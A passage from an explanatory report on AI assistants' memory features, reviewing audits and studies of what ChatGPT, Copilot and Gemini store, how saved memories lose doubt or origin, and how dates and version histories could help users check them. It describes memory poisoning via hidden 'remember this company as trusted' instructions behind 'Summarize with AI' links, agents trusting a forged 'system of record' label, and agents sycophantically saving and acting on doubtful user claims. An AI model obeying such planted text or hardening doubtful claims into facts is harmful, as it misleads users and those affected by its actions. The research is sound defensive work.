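Tests with two invented people can't show how much results vary between users. Replika's total gives some idea of the variation, falling from 49 attributes after ordinary chats to 39 after the pasted text, even though that text contained cues to remember. A difference of a few attributes between assistants is therefore weak evidence that they really differ.

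The invented users were also unusually open, revealing bank details, health problems, family conflicts and criminal behaviour in about 13 chats, so the totals are a poor guide to what an assistant holds on a typical person. The comparison between the page and the answers is more reliable, because both concern the same account and facts.

All the accounts were free, and the products have changed since. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's memory through its saved-memories controls, so they were probably looking at the older list and not the memory summary. Gemini's zero is certainly out of date, because the Memory summary that Keverenge tried appeared months after the researchers finished collecting data.

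In one respect, the audit probably understates the gap, because it could detect only facts the researchers had planted. Assistants also infer things about users and record how people use them. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces part of the hidden profile that Willison got ChatGPT to print. The profile included the age of his account, his phone model, how many days he had been active that month and the share of his conversations that used each version of ChatGPT. Willison had not told ChatGPT any of this in a chat, so a test based on planted facts would have missed it.

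These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but there is still a gap. Copilot answered 29 questions correctly while its memory page showed nothing, and neither the judging model's errors nor lucky guesses could plausibly explain that.

### What real users' saved memories contain

European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them, and some ChatGPT users have donated their copies to research. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data donated by 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The files recorded each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could match the memory to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

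Their best-known result is that ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without being told to. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store", "save" and "forget". They found only 84 messages that contained a request of this kind, and counted all the other memories as created without a request.

A keyword search can miss requests. Someone who writes "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" has asked for a memory without using any of the paper's keywords. Those keywords are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. The search can also count messages that aren't requests, such as a question about how to save money, because it contains "save". So the 96% is the share of memories with no detected request, and the true share of automatic ones may be somewhat lower.

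The general conclusion still holds. In the FORGETMENOT audit, ChatGPT kept most of the attributes from the ordinary chats, even though those chats contained no requests to remember anything. People may welcome automatic memories, but someone who never asked for a memory has less reason to check how the assistant worded it.

Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the memories. About 7% contained the kinds that the law protects most strictly, such as health or religion, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and it agreed with human labels 74% of the time in a sample of 100.

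They also found psychological content in 52% of the memories. One example was "UserName has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions." Most of these memories were less intimate. Nearly three-quarters recorded what the paper calls desires, a category that includes everyday preferences and goals.

The paper also reports that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. This figure measures the overlap in wording between a memory and the user's entire history, including earlier memories. The overlap was 47% when the comparison used only the message that prompted the memory. A memory can also share words with what a user said but change the meaning. For example, "User is allergic to penicillin" takes three of its five words from "my mother thinks I may be allergic to penicillin", and the other two would probably appear somewhere in a long history.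 The memory would score very well even though it omits that this was the mother's opinion and that she was unsure.

Another of their tests came closer to checking the meaning, by giving GPT-4o the memory and the user's history and asking how well the history supported the memory. GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess, but the person might equally have been looking for a present for a friend. Some memories scored badly only because GPT-4o could not see a file the user had uploaded. Even so, if a few per cent of memories lack support, someone with a hundred could expect several to be wrong.

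Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that checks messages before they reach the assistant. It predicts what memory a message might produce, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as more private, and human reviewers thought around nine in ten remained useful.

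Such a tool could prevent some unwanted memories, but it would not help people check the ones already stored. It could also remove information the assistant needs. For example, removing the mention of a penicillin allergy from a question about treating a throat infection makes the question more private, but the answer may be dangerous.

### Larger collections of donated chats

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. A few were much more sensitive. Two stored login details word for word, one of them the username and password for a student's database, and others listed a person's medicines and doses.

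Garimella found more about other people than expected. About 5.8% of the memories identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague, and more than a quarter of the users had at least one such memory. The memory page doesn't protect these people, because they can't open it and the user may not know whether the memories about them are true.

GPT-5 classed 99.4% of these memories as automatic. The project took a few hours, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors.

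*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a more formal study that used similar data to look at health, analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, along with 7,051 memory records. Zaman and Hoque searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu for requests to remember something, allowing for misspellings, and found no request behind 95.36% of the records. This broader search gave almost the same result as the English keywords, which answers much of the objection to them.

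The two larger studies probably do not independently confirm each other. Both found memories for exactly 766 users, and Zaman and Hoque took their data from a collection that Garimella helped to create. The studies seem to cover the same people but count their memories differently, with Zaman and Hoque grouping them by conversation.

Their health figures also need care. They report health information in 41% of the memory records, mostly a person's age, gender or occupation, which their scheme counts when someone gives it as background to a health question. Yet they gave 82% of the records the lowest risk score, which is meant for records with no personal health data. The two figures can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. The 18% of records that scored above the lowest level is probably the safer estimate.

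Zaman and Hoque found that 3.62% of the conversations and 3.63% of the memory records fell into the two highest risk levels, which does not support their claim that ChatGPT's memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health details. Their examples are more convincing evidence that ChatGPT turns passing complaints into lasting descriptions. One memory, with its details altered for privacy, describes a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough". Someone who reads that a year later can't tell whether the cough lasted a week or never went away.

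They also tried ChatGPT themselves and found that the "Memory updated" notice did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something. This is only an observation, without a count, but it means users cannot treat a missing notice as proof that ChatGPT saved nothing.

### Which findings may not apply to newer profiles

All of the donated data concerns ChatGPT's saved memories. By September 2026, according to Zaman and Hoque, the memory summary had replaced the list of saved memories as the default view. As far as they could tell, the files users download from ChatGPT no longer contained the memory entries. If so, researchers can't repeat these studies on the new system in the same way, and users have lost a record they could compare with the page.

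The 96% figure means little for a system that builds a profile of the user in the background, because almost everything in such a profile is automatic. The accuracy results may not apply to these systems either. Dash and colleagues could trace each note to one message, but a sentence in a profile may draw on dozens of chats. Combining chats could correct a mistaken guess, as when one silly conversation about a walrus had little effect on Willison's profile. It could also turn several doubtful remarks into one confident statement. None of these studies measured which happens more often.

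The share of sensitive material could also change, because ChatGPT's new system reads files and connected apps as well as chats. A person might never mention a diagnosis in a chat but have a letter about it in their email.

ChatGPT's new summary leaves things out by design, so it certainly doesn't show everything the assistant holds, but how much is missing is unknown. Gemini had nothing for users to read when the auditors checked, and it now has a page, which is a clear improvement. Jarin and colleagues plan to share their invented users and chats, so other researchers could plant the same 83 facts and test whether that page covers all of the "chat summaries and personalised insights" that Google lists among the data Gemini generates.

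Users can try a small version of this themselves by mentioning a harmless, made-up detail in a chat, such as a pet tortoise, and looking for it on the memory page a few days later. They could then delete that chat and, in a new one, ask for a shopping list for their pet. If the list includes tortoise food but the page doesn't mention a tortoise, the page is incomplete.

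## What should a record say about where a memory came from?

Even a complete memory page would list sentences without showing what each one is based on. A user who has forgotten the chat about the sore throat could not tell from "User is allergic to penicillin" that the claim began as their mother's guess.

A doctor would want that history too. *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy*, a medical review, classes patients as low risk if they have only a family history of the allergy, or an unknown reaction more than ten years ago without worrying features. According to *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, clinicians can evaluate an allergy label partly by reviewing the patient's history, which the bare note doesn't include.

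### The penicillin note with its origin attached

Medical software already has fields for this information, though they help only if somebody fills them in. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, gives each allergy entry a verification status. An entry can start as "unconfirmed", which by HL7's definition means nobody has objectively verified it, and a clinician can later change it to "refuted". HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* also separates the asserter, who made the claim, from the recorder, who entered it.

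A provenance record for an assistant's memory could have six fields. A full record would carry dates as well.

| Field | In the penicillin record | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker or document | You, passing on your mother's opinion | A relative's opinion, or a line from a pasted letter, treated as the user's own knowledge |
| Original words | "my mother thinks I may be allergic to penicillin" | A rewording that changed the meaning |
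| Conversation | Link to the chat about a sore throat | A remark taken out of context, such as a question asked for a friend |
| Stated or inferred | Inferred: you mentioned a possible allergy, and the assistant concluded that you have one | A guess presented as something the user said |
| Certainty | Unsure and second-hand | A possibility stored as a fact |
| Written by | The assistant, without a request | An entry the user never asked for |

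The bare note is enough for a user who knows the claim is false, perhaps because they took penicillin last winter without trouble or because the allergy is their brother's. But to a user who half remembers a family story, "User is allergic to penicillin" looks like confirmation. Neither version establishes whether they are allergic, but the full record shows that the assistant has no more information than they do. They can then ask their mother what happened, or ask a doctor about a test.

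If a product could show only one of these fields, it should probably show the original words. Software has to fill in most of the others and can get them wrong. In this example, it could easily mark the memory as "stated", because the user mentioned both penicillin and an allergy. The user would need the quotation to notice the error. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed complained that the assistant summarised too much, and thought that users should edit memories themselves without the model refining them.

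Sometimes a detail in a memory came from the assistant. In one case that Dash and colleagues reproduce, a user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation. ChatGPT then saved a memory that this person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, a detail that wasn't in the user's message. Dash and colleagues also suggest that earlier memories may shape later ones, so a record should link to the original remark or document. A link to another memory would only show the user an earlier paraphrase.

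### How a guess becomes a fact in storage

Memory software shortens what it stores, and it often drops the words that show how far to trust a claim. Developers tune it to save space and time and to retrieve the right answer, and a phrase like "my mother thinks" helps with none of these. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) calls a rewrite "factwashing" if it keeps a claim but removes who said it, how sure they were or when it was true.

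Kwon tested this on mem0, a memory product for developers, using ten remarks that contained hearsay. One was "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". mem0 recorded that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which leaves out that this was a rumour and adds a date nobody gave. A reader would probably trust the new sentence more because of the date.

Mem0 saved something from eight of the ten remarks, and Kwon's checking tool flagged five of those memories. The tool also wrongly flagged one of five memories made from well-sourced statements, so five out of eight is only a rough estimate of how often mem0 makes this mistake.

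Memories can also go wrong in other ways. When Kwon examined 29 faulty memories made from business emails, only two had lost a qualification of this kind. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, an email asking Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report became "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". In conversations that Kwon had written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 faulty memories had lost a qualification. The samples are small and Kwon labelled them alone. On a second pass through 40 of the email memories, Kwon gave the same label only 70% of the time. But the Lynn example shows why a certainty field is not enough. The email expressed no doubt for the field to record, so a user would have to read the email to find out that the software had made up the relationship.

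Asking another model to check the memories may not solve the problem. Kwon asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether each of 44 memories would mislead a later reader, and it missed 14 of the 20 that Kwon considered misleading. Its explanations suggest that it passed a memory whenever the central claim had survived. Users who see their own remark quoted next to the memory can compare the memory with how seriously they meant the remark.

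### Why a warning label is not enough

The wording of a memory also affects what the assistant does with it. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon set up five language models as agents that decide who may use a company's systems. For each request, an agent could grant access, deny it or refer the decision to a person. The agent's memory falsely described an employee, Alice, as an administrator, although she was only allowed to view things.

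When the memory stated this flatly, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. That figure depends on the mix of requests Kwon chose, so the comparison with other wordings is more informative. Adding that "a user states" it made almost no difference to four of the models, and falsely claiming that it came from the "system of record" made no difference to any. But when the memory said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to 40% or less for every model and to zero for two.

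The models responded to how confident the sentence sounded and largely ignored where it came from. Some expressions of doubt worked poorly, and four models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement. But GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon tested separately, nearly always discounted hearsay, so newer assistants may handle such wording better.

Kwon then instructed the software that writes the memories to preserve any doubt the speaker had expressed. The share of requests the agent wrongly granted fell from 45% to 10%, and the share it referred to a person rose from 35% to 70%. The software still saved the claim, and the agent still acted on it when the original statement was confident and well founded.

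Labeling memories as "unverified" worked less well. When the label was added to memories that mem0 had already rewritten, the models still wrongly granted between 28% and 52% of requests, compared with 72% without it. Kwon's explanation is that the memory itself is still worded as certain, so a model can use it and ignore the label. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory made the models refer every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. A second source helped more. When the three models Kwon tested could check the memory against a staff directory, they made every decision correctly, though the directory in this test was always right.

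The penicillin note should therefore express the doubt in the sentence itself. "User's mother thinks they may be allergic to penicillin" should work better than "User is allergic to penicillin (unverified)". An agent filling in the dentist's form should also have something to check the memory against, such as a medical record or the user's own answer. But Kwon invented all the scenarios and did not measure how often such errors happen in real use.

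### What helps doubt survive consolidation

A memory worded as uncertain can still end up stated as fact when the system later condenses it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether the layout of a note affects this. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two forms that gave the same source and degree of certainty. One form put these details in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines labelled "source" and "certainty". A model then condensed each claim, together with several unrelated notes, into 25 words, or 12 in the hardest version. A model that had not seen the original judged whether the result still presented the claim as uncertain or second-hand.

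Labelled lines preserved the doubt more often than brackets did on both models. The doubt survived in 30.3% of trials with labels versus 14.4% with brackets on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 56.1% versus 40.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kwon then published a prediction and the rule for judging it, repeated the Haiku test with 60 new claims, and again found a gain of about 15 percentage points.

Kwon had correctly predicted this result, reasoning that a model that condenses text might treat brackets as mere phrasing and labelled lines as content. Further tests did not support a single reason for the result. Labels helped on both models, and extra length helped on neither. Stating the doubt in full sentences raised survival by 12.5 points on Haiku but made almost no difference on Sonnet. Developers can conclude that they should state doubt explicitly and test how best to do so on the model they use.

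Even with labels, the doubt disappeared in about 70% of the Haiku trials, often because the model dropped the whole claim. The limits in these trials were very tight, but Kwon found only a small advantage for labels when the model had more room. Labels worked worst when sources disagreed, because the format had only one line for the source. If the user's mother suspects an allergy and a doctor doubts it, a record needs room for both views.

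*Manufactured Confidence* tested whether an agent acts on a label that is in front of it, and found that labels fail. *Explicit, Not Longer* found that labels help, but it measured whether the label is still there after the system has condensed the note. These results do not really conflict, because an agent could ignore a label that survives. Neither paper follows a labelled memory from storage to a decision, so it is unclear how much the extra 15 points would improve what an assistant does.

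Neither paper tested people, so a label that a model ignores could still be useful to someone reading the memory page. Developers therefore have good reason to use both tentative wording for the model and labelled fields for the user. A program can also check labelled fields, for instance by rejecting a record that names no source when the original remark named one.

### When the doubtful claim is the user's own

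A record of where a claim came from cannot show that the claim is true, and sometimes the user is mistaken. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB), which tests what happens when an agent saves a user's doubtful claim. Sycophancy here means going along with the user against better judgement.

In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and promotes a method of keeping everything, called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent advises the client to catalogue every item.

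Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks of this kind with 16 models and two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, the user made the claim in one chat and asked three questions for which it could matter in a second. The agent had no access to the first chat during the second, so it could carry the claim over only by saving it. Another model judged whether the later answers relied on the claim. On average across four measures, the answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not.

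Saving may not explain the whole difference, because agents may have saved the claims they were already inclined to accept, though the difference was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In a further test with one model, strongly instructing Hermes-Agent not to save doubtful claims reduced its reliance on them from 35.3% to 29.3%. The newest models relied on doubtful claims less often overall, but were still 2.4 times as likely to do so after saving them.

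The agents also changed claims when saving them. Mao and colleagues report that the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it in 38.8% of runs and dropped the attribution in 25.0%. The 38.8% is hard to interpret because the measure can't cover saved notes alone. Among runs in which the agent did what the user wanted, they count more claims with added authority (75.2%) than saved claims (68.6%).

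If the record included the user's original words, the user could see that they had given an opinion about their own belongings and that the agent had turned it into a rule for a client. But even an accurate record wouldn't help a user who firmly believes in Sentimental Archiving, because they would see nothing wrong with it. The assistant or someone else has to challenge claims like that.

The record can also help the user find what to correct. In Hermes-Agent, retracting the claim in conversation lowered the agent's reliance on it from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to edit the stored note lowered it to 30.3%.

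### Text that the user did not write

A memory's origin matters most when the words came from someone who stands to gain from what the assistant remembers. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future.

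Microsoft's researchers checked links in emails for 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and the researchers traced the practice to free tools promoted to website owners as a way to get AI assistants to mention them. These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many users ended up with such a memory. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some methods reported earlier no longer worked on Copilot.

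Microsoft advises people to delete "memories you don't remember creating". This is a poor test for most users because ChatGPT usually saves memories without being asked. Someone who followed it strictly would delete almost every memory, including an accurate one about an allergy.

A source field might not help either. The text arrives in the box where the user normally types, so a simple system would record the user as the speaker. The entry might then read "User considers this company a trusted source" and list "You" as its origin. This is worse than listing no origin, because it appears to settle where the memory came from.

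The record should show whether the user typed or pasted the words, or whether they came from a file, an email or a link on a website. The software should take this from its own log of where the text entered, not from claims in the text, since Kwon's models accepted a forged "system of record" without question. For pasted text, the log would show only that the user pasted it, so the user would have to remember where it came from. Seeing the original words would help, since people would probably notice that a sales pitch wasn't their own writing.

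If the record named the website behind the link, the user could see that a company had asked to be recommended. The record still would not show whether the company is trustworthy, and it would not cover pages that influenced one answer without leaving a memory.

### Conclusions the user never stated

A record can't quote a single sentence as the source of an inferred memory, because the system reached it by combining what the user said with general knowledge. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, give the example of a woman who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. From that request alone, a model could guess her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health.

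Monteiro and colleagues wanted to find out which inferences people accept, so they built a tool that makes inferences about a person from their exported ChatGPT conversations and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated 215 inferences about themselves. They were mostly curious, and their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

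People were much less comfortable with intrusive conclusions that surprised them, rating their comfort at 1.74 on average, compared with 3.17 for intrusive conclusions that did not. Fifteen participants were concerned about how the system could have known something, as well as what it knew. Showing the evidence would explain how the system knew, though it would not necessarily make the conclusion welcome.

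The participants considered 77% of the conclusions accurate. A record could have shown where several of the wrong ones came from. One participant pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the tool inferred that they were interested in acting. A third complained that the system treated something mentioned once as "a large core memory". Some errors came from another person using the same account.

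In each of these cases, the user needs to see which messages the conclusion is based on and how many there are. Participants used this evidence to work out what had gone wrong and to decide whether to correct a conclusion or limit its use. The record should also mark the entry as inferred, because a user who doesn't remember saying something may wrongly assume that they said it and forgot.

In 15 of the 215 cases, people were uncomfortable with a conclusion they rated as accurate. These conclusions tended to concern emotional matters, identity or unpublished work. People were most comfortable with the AI company using conclusions about their interests (4.17) and least comfortable with it using conclusions about their relationships (3.11). They were much less willing to let advertisers or outside tools that act on a user's behalf use any of this information. Users need a way to restrict or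 remove conclusions that are true but unwelcome, which a better record of where those conclusions came from won't provide.

Monteiro and colleagues studied a small group who knew a lot about AI. The researchers' tool drew the conclusions, so they may differ from what ChatGPT itself infers. Participants chose half of the conclusions they rated, and the tool picked the rest for their sensitivity, so the averages don't describe a typical conclusion. The examples of how conclusions go wrong are the more useful part of the study.

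### Too much to read and too much to keep

Six fields for each of a hundred memories would give the user 600 things to read. The usual solution is a layered display, which shows a short version first and the rest on request. The first layer could read "Your mother thinks you may be allergic to penicillin", followed by "from your chat about a sore throat". Opening the entry would show the quotation and the remaining fields. The page could visibly mark only inferred memories, second-hand claims and text from outside, since their origins are most likely to surprise someone.

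A layered record only works if the first layer is accurate on its own. If it shows "User is allergic to penicillin" and keeps the mother's doubt one tap away, most people will never see the doubt. Monteiro's participants looked at the evidence, but they were in a paid 90-minute session about doing that, so the study can't show how many people would open such a record at home.

The other objection is that full records store more private information, and a layered display doesn't address it. The quotation about penicillin reveals little, but another might come from a message about a divorce or a friend's illness. Some memories already identify people other than the user, and keeping the original words would probably create more of these memories. A copied quotation might also remain after the user deletes the chat to remove those words.

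Products can avoid much of this copying by linking to the chat, which they usually store anyway. The link stops working if the user deletes the chat, as already happens with Claude's topics. The assistant could then ask whether to delete the memory too or keep it with a short quotation from the chat. The question would be worth the interruption for an allergy or a payment instruction. For a preference for short emails, the product could keep the memory without a source and not ask, because a user who no longer wants short emails can say so without knowing where the preference came from.

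## How can a person see when a memory was recorded and how it has changed?

A record of origin describes how a memory began, but the memory can become inaccurate later, when the user's life changes or the system rewrites the text. Users need dates to notice this. A single date next to each memory could mislead them, because it might refer to any of four different events.

### Four dates in one trip

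Suppose the user tells ChatGPT in May about the July trip to Singapore, then cancels the trip in June without mentioning it. In August, the background process rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026", as in OpenAI's example. In September, the assistant fills in an insurance form that asks about recent trips abroad, and it enters Singapore.

| Date | In the example | What the user can check with it |
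|---|---|---|
| When the fact held | July, according to the memory | Whether it matches what really happened |
| When the user said it | May | How old the evidence is |
| When the system last rewrote it | August | Whether the wording is still the original |
| When the assistant last used it | September | Which answers or forms may contain the error |

If the memory page showed only the August date, the user might think they had confirmed the trip then, even though they last mentioned it in May. Showing only the September date would also mislead them, because a recently used memory looks reliable whether or not it is true.

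An assistant that reads a connected mailbox for the first time today may store a fact from an email sent in 2019. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on assistants that work from such records, points out that a record can reach the system after the fact in it has stopped being true. The page should therefore show both the date of the email and the date the assistant read it.

Software can store all of these dates. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that separately records when an event happened, when the system first stored it and when the system last changed the entry. The system also records when it last used each fact.

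### Event time and recording time

Zep, a company that sells memory software to developers, tracks when something happened separately from when it was recorded. Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs* explains that Graphiti, the company's open-source library, can store four dates for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the software stored it, and when the software marked it as outdated.

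A language model works out the real-world dates from the message. In an example from Zep's *Facts*, a message dated 15 May 2025 says that Bob started working at Acme a week ago, so Zep dates the job from 8 May. These dates also help when people mention events out of order. Suppose Josh says he divorced Jane last month and then mentions that he married her in August 2005. Graphiti compares the dates of the two events and marks the marriage as over, whereas software that relied on the latest message would record him as married.

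The two timelines help explain a mistake. Suppose the user cancelled the Singapore trip in June but didn't tell the assistant until October. In September, the system had no record of the cancellation, so it couldn't have detected that the insurance form was wrong. If the system had recorded the cancellation in June, the mistake would have come from using a memory it should have dropped, and telling the assistant again might not help.

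The dates can be wrong, and Zep warns that they do not establish that a fact is true. When a message gives only a year, Graphiti instructs the model to record midnight on 1 January, so a memory page that displayed the stored date would look far more exact than what the user said. According to Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates*, the software now dates a plan from when someone states it, whereas previously it could give the plan a future date. That makes sense for the plan, but a user who saw "from May" beside a July trip would need to know whether the date referred to the plan or the trip.

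An assistant may also ignore the dates it has. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated memories, found that Graphiti marks facts as outdated when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the mark. Zep passes the dates to the model along with the facts, so the model could still detect that a fact is outdated. But *STALE* (2026), which tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly conflicted with an old memory, found that a model can identify a memory as outdated without applying the update. A last-used date would let the user catch this. If it is later than the date on which the system marked the memory as outdated, the user has good reason to check what the assistant did.

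### What automatic rewriting removes

Old facts can make an assistant less accurate, which is a good reason to drop or rewrite them. In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of memory on invented conversations about software projects. When they gave a model the entire history with every question, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 70.5% over 540 simulated days, as more outdated and conflicting values built up.

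Overwriting old facts causes a different problem. In a shorter test, the researchers asked 93 questions about what had been true at an earlier date. Mem0, which overwrites a memory when the fact changes, answered 27 correctly, compared with 74 for the model that had the full history. For another 27 questions, mem0 gave a value from after the date in question.

The researchers' own system, LEDGER, answered 69. When a fact changes, LEDGER adds an end date to the old entry and creates a new one. It then stops using the old value to answer questions about the present, but can still use it for questions about the past.

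These figures favor LEDGER somewhat, because Islam and colleagues designed both the system and the test. Mem0 also differs from LEDGER in how it extracts and searches for facts, so overwriting may not explain the whole difference. LEDGER also treats the date a fact was stated as the date it became true, so if a user says "we migrated last Tuesday", it records the date of the message as the migration date.

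Losing the old version matters most after the assistant has acted. Suppose the user discovers the mistake in October and corrects the memory to "You cancelled your July trip to Singapore". If the product overwrites the old text, the page shows only the corrected memory, which doesn't explain why the insurance form was wrong. The user can't tell whether the assistant relied on a false memory, misread a correct one or invented the trip.

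To see how a memory has changed, a person needs its old wording as well as its dates. When Graphiti marks a fact as outdated, it also rewrites the sentence. In Zep's example, a note that Maria is a junior manager becomes one saying that she held that job until she was promoted. The new sentence reads well, but if the model got the promotion wrong, the mistake is now in both the old fact and the new one. Graphiti also stores the messages it receives, so a developer could look up what Maria said. Users of a consumer assistant would need a page that shows those messages.

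### What a readable history contains

Kim and colleagues suggest borrowing from version control, the software programmers use to track changes to a project, which records who did what, when and why. For a wider audience, they recommend the simpler histories people know from cloud services. A history of the Singapore memory could look like this:

| Date | Wording | Changed by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
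| 12 May | "You're going to Singapore in July" | The assistant, from your chat about hotels | You mentioned a work trip |
| 2 August | "You went to Singapore in July 2026" | Automatic update | July had passed; no new message from you |

The last entry under "Reason" reveals the error because it shows that the system assumed the trip had happened. The user would learn little from "updated" alone. Software can record the reason when it makes the change. A write-up of a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026 describes a memory system that stores which messages or documents were responsible when new information contradicts a fact. If there is no such message, as in August, the history should show that clearly.

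A user should also be able to restore an earlier version. This is useful when a rewrite has lost information, such as when the system shortens "User's mother thinks they may be allergic to penicillin" to "User is allergic to penicillin". Restoring wouldn't fix the Singapore memory, because the earlier version, "You're going to Singapore in July", is also false, so the user needs to correct it.

The next automatic update could undo the repair. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a ChatGPT user asks for a version history and a way to pin exact memories so that the system can't rewrite or merge them. Pinning suits an allergy better than a travel plan, because a pinned plan would go out of date.

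A history can also keep information the user wanted to remove. Someone who deletes a memory about an illness, for example, would not expect to find its old wording in the history. To prevent this, LEDGER erases every version of a deleted fact and leaves a marker that records the deletion but not the content.

Sometimes memories disappear without anyone deleting them. OpenAI's status page describes an incident in which some ChatGPT users lost memories, and an update during the repair reported only partial recovery. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* advises people to copy their memories into a document. Users can't paste the copy back and have to ask ChatGPT to remember each item again, so the new entries would probably have new dates. The memory page has no history, so users can also compare dated copies made a few months apart to see what changed.

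### How rare histories are

Kim and colleagues examined the architecture of 14 memory tools to find out what the designs let people and software do. They looked at features including how each tool structures and searches memories and what data it attaches to them. They list a timestamp among the attached data for only five tools.

They also looked at the operations that 15 systems support, such as adding, editing and restoring memories. Some systems have several kinds of memory with different controls, so the researchers assessed 22 parts separately. The counts below come from their results and leave out partial support and workarounds.

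| What the design allows | Parts of systems, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The system edits memories without the user's approval | 14 |
| The system edits memories with the user's approval | 3 |
| The user sees which memories the system used | 5 |
| The system tracks changes to memories | 4 |
| The user restores an earlier version | 1 |

Only ChatGPT's saved memories let users restore a version. Zep and Graphiti do not count as tracking changes in this survey, despite their four dates. Mem0 does count, even though it did badly on Islam and colleagues' questions about the past. Both findings about Mem0 could be right if it logs changes somewhere its search does not cover.

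The counts show that developers have often let software change memories without giving people a way to review or undo the changes. What share of consumer assistants keeps a history of changes is still unknown, because the researchers started from well-known systems and added others they came across, and many of the 15 are developer tools or research prototypes.

Kim and colleagues argue that permanent deletion also discourages people from removing old memories. Users may prefer to keep a memory they doubt, so the store fills with old material. This is plausible, but the survey covered designs and did not test how people behave.

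OpenAI's help page lists a version history for saved memories, available to some users, but does not explain whether the history includes the reason for each change or who made it. The newer memory summary needs a history more than saved memories do, because the system updates it continually. Google's Memory summary has one, so a history is possible for an overview page.

### A fault whose only symptom was absence

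A version history helps when a memory has changed, but some memories cause problems because they stay the same. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how the author told an AI research-collecting tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work, which seemed responsible at the time. Over the following year, much of the most useful material on AI in education began to appear as preprints and as papers from AI companies, and the tool filtered it out for months.

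Illingworth noticed nothing wrong, because the tool did what he had told it to do. "The only symptom of a rule like that is an absence," he writes. Colleagues kept emailing him papers that the tool should have found, and he took this as a sign that he was well connected. Eventually he thought to read the memory file.

A record of origin would have shown, correctly, that he had written the rule himself, and a version history would have shown no changes. The date he wrote it would have been a better clue, because a year-old instruction about a fast-moving subject is worth rechecking, but he would have had to open the file to see it. The tool could have alerted him to the missing papers by reporting with each batch how many the rule had removed, with a link to them.

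### Expiry dates and periodic review

An expiry date would suit the Singapore plan. The memory could stop influencing answers at the end of July, and the next time the trip mattered, the assistant could ask whether it had taken place. This would avoid the false rewrite in August. The expired entry should stay on the page for a while in case the user wants to restore it.

Choosing the date is harder for other memories. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) notes that the same type of information can be lasting for one user and temporary for another. "User is in Singapore" might be true for a week or for decades. A fixed time limit for each type would therefore delete some facts too early and keep others too long.

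Some systems delete memories that go unused. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes one that gives each memory a score, R = e^(−t/S), where t is the number of days since the system last used that memory. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. The system deletes a memory when its score falls below a set threshold.

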